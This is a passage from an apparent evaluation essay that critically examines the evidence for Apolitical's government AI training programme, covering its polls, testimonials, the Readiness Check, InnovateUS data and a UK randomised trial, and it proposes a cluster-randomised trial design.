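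Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* gives a more serious example, from the Australian state of Victoria. A child protection official with no AI training used ChatGPT for help with a court report. The official pasted in private information about the family and missed that the chatbot had understated the danger. The case is a good argument for training, but the training would have to make people more careful, which a question about confidence does not measure.

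### Testimonials

Apolitical's 2025 report supports its claims with stories about individual learners. Edward Kipkalya, who works for a Kenyan foundation, took AI Fundamentals and then ran sessions for young public servants, many of whom feared that AI would take their jobs. The headline quotes him as saying that "at least half" of those he worked with changed their perspective, but the text below it gives the figure as 40%.

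Apolitical does not give the number of people in the sessions, so neither figure means much. The change was also one of opinion. Whether AI will take public servants' jobs is an open question, so becoming less afraid that it will is not evidence of learning. Kipkalya's own teaching may have contributed more to the change than the course he had taken. Apolitical used his praise again in its May 2026 announcement, where it called him "a public servant", although his employer is a foundation.

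Kipkalya has a background in software engineering. Two other learners in the report also knew a lot about AI already. Meera Alshamsi, a data specialist in the UAE, was taking a master's degree in AI, and Tommaso Emanuelli, an Italian pharmacist, had trained in machine learning. By contrast, most of the people the Campus now counts are staff taking an introductory course, many because they have to.

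The most concrete result in these stories is Ask Nim, an AI careers assistant that Cameron King's team at Kingston council launched with Accenture and a coaching firm. About 40 people a day were using it. King said the Campus's forum had inspired him to be more innovative, but Apolitical does not say that the forum led to Ask Nim.

### Polls of AI use

Apolitical has polled people on its platform about generative AI since March 2023, when 39% of 289 respondents were using it at work. By July 2025 the share was 82% of 304. For the last two surveys in the series, Apolitical also published how many people had received guidance or training:

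| | June 2024 (592 people) | July 2025 (304 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at work | 59% | 82% |
| Have received guidance on it | 35% | 51% |
| Have received AI training | 15% | 25% |

The rise in use is too large to be due to chance, since random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about six percentage points in 2023 and four in 2025. But the samples were not random. Respondents had joined a learning platform and then chosen to answer a poll about AI, and both steps favour people interested in the subject. The membership may also have changed as the Campus grew, in which case part of the rise comes from different people answering.

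Apolitical has nevertheless presented the results as true of public servants in general. When it announced the Google.org grant in June 2024, it quoted Scott as saying that 60% of public servants were already using generative AI in their work. In a survey by Oliver Giesecke of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, about a quarter of civil servants used it, and one in six used it at least weekly. Apolitical's 2025 report appears to cite the same survey, which it dates to 2024, but gives figures only for particular occupations, such as 71% in higher education and 9% of social workers.

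More recent survey results are closer together. *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Google, the Campus's funder, sponsored the survey, so it is not fully independent, but it did not rely on Apolitical's members. Surveys on Apolitical's platform may have represented public servants poorly in 2024 and better by 2026, as AI use became normal.

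A count of actual use is more reliable than any of these polls. The General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the US government, reported that 35% of its employees used its internal chatbot at least once in the first five weeks. The figure covers everyone at the agency, including people who would not answer a poll about AI.

The 2025 poll also gives a reason to doubt that training is behind the growth in use. If 82% of respondents used generative AI and only 25% had received training, at least 57% used it untrained. This is a strong case for offering training, but it also means that most users started without help from the Campus or any other course.

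In a January 2025 poll of 625 people, 39% chose training as what they most needed to feel confident with AI, 29% chose guidelines on using it responsibly, and 14% chose time and encouragement to experiment. People on a training platform are likely to favour training. The demand for guidelines is notable because a government can write them without buying a course.

### The Readiness Check and event sign-ups

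The AI Readiness Check had received nearly 9,000 submissions by May 2026, and Apolitical calls it the largest global dataset on AI capability in government. Among 435 leaders who had taken it by June 2025, 72% said their organisation was running AI pilots or planned to within a year. Only 51% had plans to expand their pilots, and 49% had a strategy for adopting AI.

Apolitical's January 2026 briefing, which covers nearly 5,000 checks from 2025, has similar results. According to Apolitical, 76% of public servants were using generative AI, and 70% of leaders reported running or planning pilots. But only 41% of leaders said their organisation had a plan for buying AI systems, and 36% said it was getting its data ready.

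Only 26% of implementers, the people who deliver AI projects, said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI. This is the most worrying result, because their mistakes could affect thousands of citizens and they were already on a website that teaches the subject. Still, someone can work responsibly without knowing a framework by name.

The data have some problems. Apolitical reported in July 2025 that participants came from more than 100 countries, but Apolitical (2026) wrote in February that the year's 5,000 participants came from 26. It may have left out countries with few respondents, but it does not say so. The 72% is a share of leaders, not organisations, and several leaders may work for the same organisation. Apolitical also describes the 72% as "nearly two-thirds", although it is more than two-thirds.

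The Check provides little evidence of the courses' effect, because Apolitical recommends it as a starting point and many people presumably take it before any training. Apolitical could learn more by comparing people's answers before and after a course. Because the Check is anonymous, Apolitical would first need a way to match each person's two results, such as a code that learners choose themselves.

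Event sign-ups are better evidence of what public servants want than poll answers, since signing up takes more effort. In 2024 and 2025, 2,757 people registered for events on using AI tools in government, 2,408 for events on using AI to work faster and 2,011 for events on writing prompts. Events on regulation drew 845 registrations, open data 636 and protecting democracy 473. These figures support Apolitical's decision to teach mostly the use of AI, although few public servants work in regulation, and 845 could be a large share of those who do.

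Registrations for the six topics total 9,130, close to the "9,000+ attendees" Apolitical reports for all its events. Many people who register for a free online event don't attend, so the attendance figure may actually count registrations.

### A larger American dataset

InnovateUS, the American programme that also has a Google.org grant, published a report in October 2026 on its lessons from training more than 250,000 public servants. That is half the Campus's total, but InnovateUS has published much more about its learners. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives the number of survey responses as 106,300 before a course and 67,002 after one, collected between June 2024 and May 2026.

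Before their first course, 51% of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14% had tried it only outside work. About a third had used it in their job, compared with 82% in Apolitical's July 2025 poll. Both groups came to a website to learn, so the gap shows how much these figures depend on who answers. Among people who did not use AI, 28% said it did not apply to their role, 23% did not know how to use it and 19% were not sure they were allowed to.

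Learners, especially beginners, were better able to imagine practical uses for AI after a course. In a New York State pilot that used InnovateUS courses, overall confidence rose by 36%, according to GovTech. Staff there could also practise with a chatbot powered by Google's Gemini, so the courses may not account for the whole increase.

Surveying people before and after a course is better than asking them only at the end whether they have improved, because they don't have to remember how confident they used to be. But InnovateUS received 37% fewer responses after courses than before them. If the people who didn't respond were mostly those who had lost interest, average confidence would rise even if nobody's confidence changed. The learners were also volunteers, and InnovateUS has no comparison group.

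InnovateUS is more open than Apolitical about what it does not know. Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, who presented the findings for Reboot Democracy, a blog linked to the programme, wrote that the bigger question is whether learning affects everyday work and improves services for residents. They made this the next task for InnovateUS's research group. Apolitical has announced no similar plan, though it has five times as many responses about effectiveness as a decent survey needs.

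### The British trial

The UK government has tested a different Apolitical programme much more rigorously. The Digital Excellence Programme, an online course for senior civil servants, includes a 2023 module called *Building AI Confidence in Government*. According to the Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial*, the consultancy ICF randomly assigned volunteers either to take three modules, including the AI one, or to wait until after the trial. ICF's *Helping the UK Civil Service with impact and evaluation insights* describes it as the first randomised trial of a Civil Service training course.

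ICF compared 47 people who had the training with 68 who had not. The trained group scored higher on a survey of attitudes, behaviour and intentions, averaging 153.9 against 144.8. The averages on the AI questions were 51.6 and 48.2. ICF found no significant difference in how productive people said they were.

The attitude result is promising but may overstate the training's effect. Of the 158 people who signed up, 43 did not answer the final survey. If the groups started at about the same size, around 40% of the trained group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. The people who stayed were probably the keenest, which would make the training look more effective than it was. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated themselves.

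The productivity result is weak evidence against the training's effectiveness. With groups this small, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is roughly half the typical gap between one person's score and the average. Few courses lasting several hours affect people's work that much. ICF had also written the productivity questions for this trial, and nobody had checked them in other studies. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation of the Digital Excellence Programme for senior leaders* (2025) calls the results "not definitive".

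Only 60% of participants found the course relevant to their role, compared with 87% on the Campus, and 45% said they could practise what they had learned during their work. They asked for more practical applications and for an update of the AI module, because the technology had changed since 2023. The Campus's flagship course also dates from 2023.

Another British trial shows why a knowledge test is necessary. The *Evaluation Academy final evaluation report* covers a programme that prepares civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. Participants rated their confidence in delivering the training about one point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. They also did better on a knowledge test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and many already knew the subject well, which left less room for improvement. A survey of confidence alone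 would have made the programme look like a clear success.

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) comes closer to measuring real work. Its author, an adviser in Brazil's Federal District who also teaches AI at the district's school of government, describes two government offices where productivity rose after staff learned a structured way of using AI. For the health department's internal control office, the paper compares 2024 with the year before. Other changes in the office could explain the gains, and the author has a stake in the method. The paper also argues that generic AI training does not solve the problem in public service. If that is right, it would count against a four-hour introduction that teachers, nurses and tax inspectors all take.

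### A better evaluation

A government about to introduce the flagship course could test whether it works by choosing at random which offices take it first. Randomising offices is better than randomising individuals, because colleagues share what they learn. All the offices should have the same chatbot and written rules, so that the trial measures the effect of the training rather than of access to the tool. One group would get nothing more, another would take the flagship course, and a third, to test the Brazilian argument, would spend the same four hours practising on its own work with an instructor.

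Evaluators should give everyone the same tasks before the training and six months after it. Staff could summarise a case file, analyse a spreadsheet, find an invented source in a chatbot's answer and decide which documents are too sensitive to paste in. Markers should not know who took which course. Chatbot logs would show whether staff kept using AI, and office records would show whether cases moved faster or contained fewer errors. The analysis should include people who never finished the course, because a course is less useful if half the staff abandon it.

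Each group would need about 400 people to detect a fairly small effect (0.2 standard deviations) if people were randomly assigned one by one. Randomly assigning whole offices of 20 would roughly double that number, because people in the same office tend to be alike. Three groups would then need about 2,400 people in 120 offices, which is little more than 1% of the number Apolitical says have finished the course in Rwanda.

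The UK Civil Service has already shown that such trials are practical. Besides ICF's pilot, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Achieving your Potential Training Pilot*, by Schuster, Steenmans and Woodhouse, reports a randomised trial of a course for future managers. Outside researchers should run the Campus trial and publish their plan before it starts, as ICF did, because Apolitical and Google.org both have an interest in the result. The offices that wait could take the course afterwards. Few governments can train all their staff in the same week, so some offices would have to wait even without a trial.
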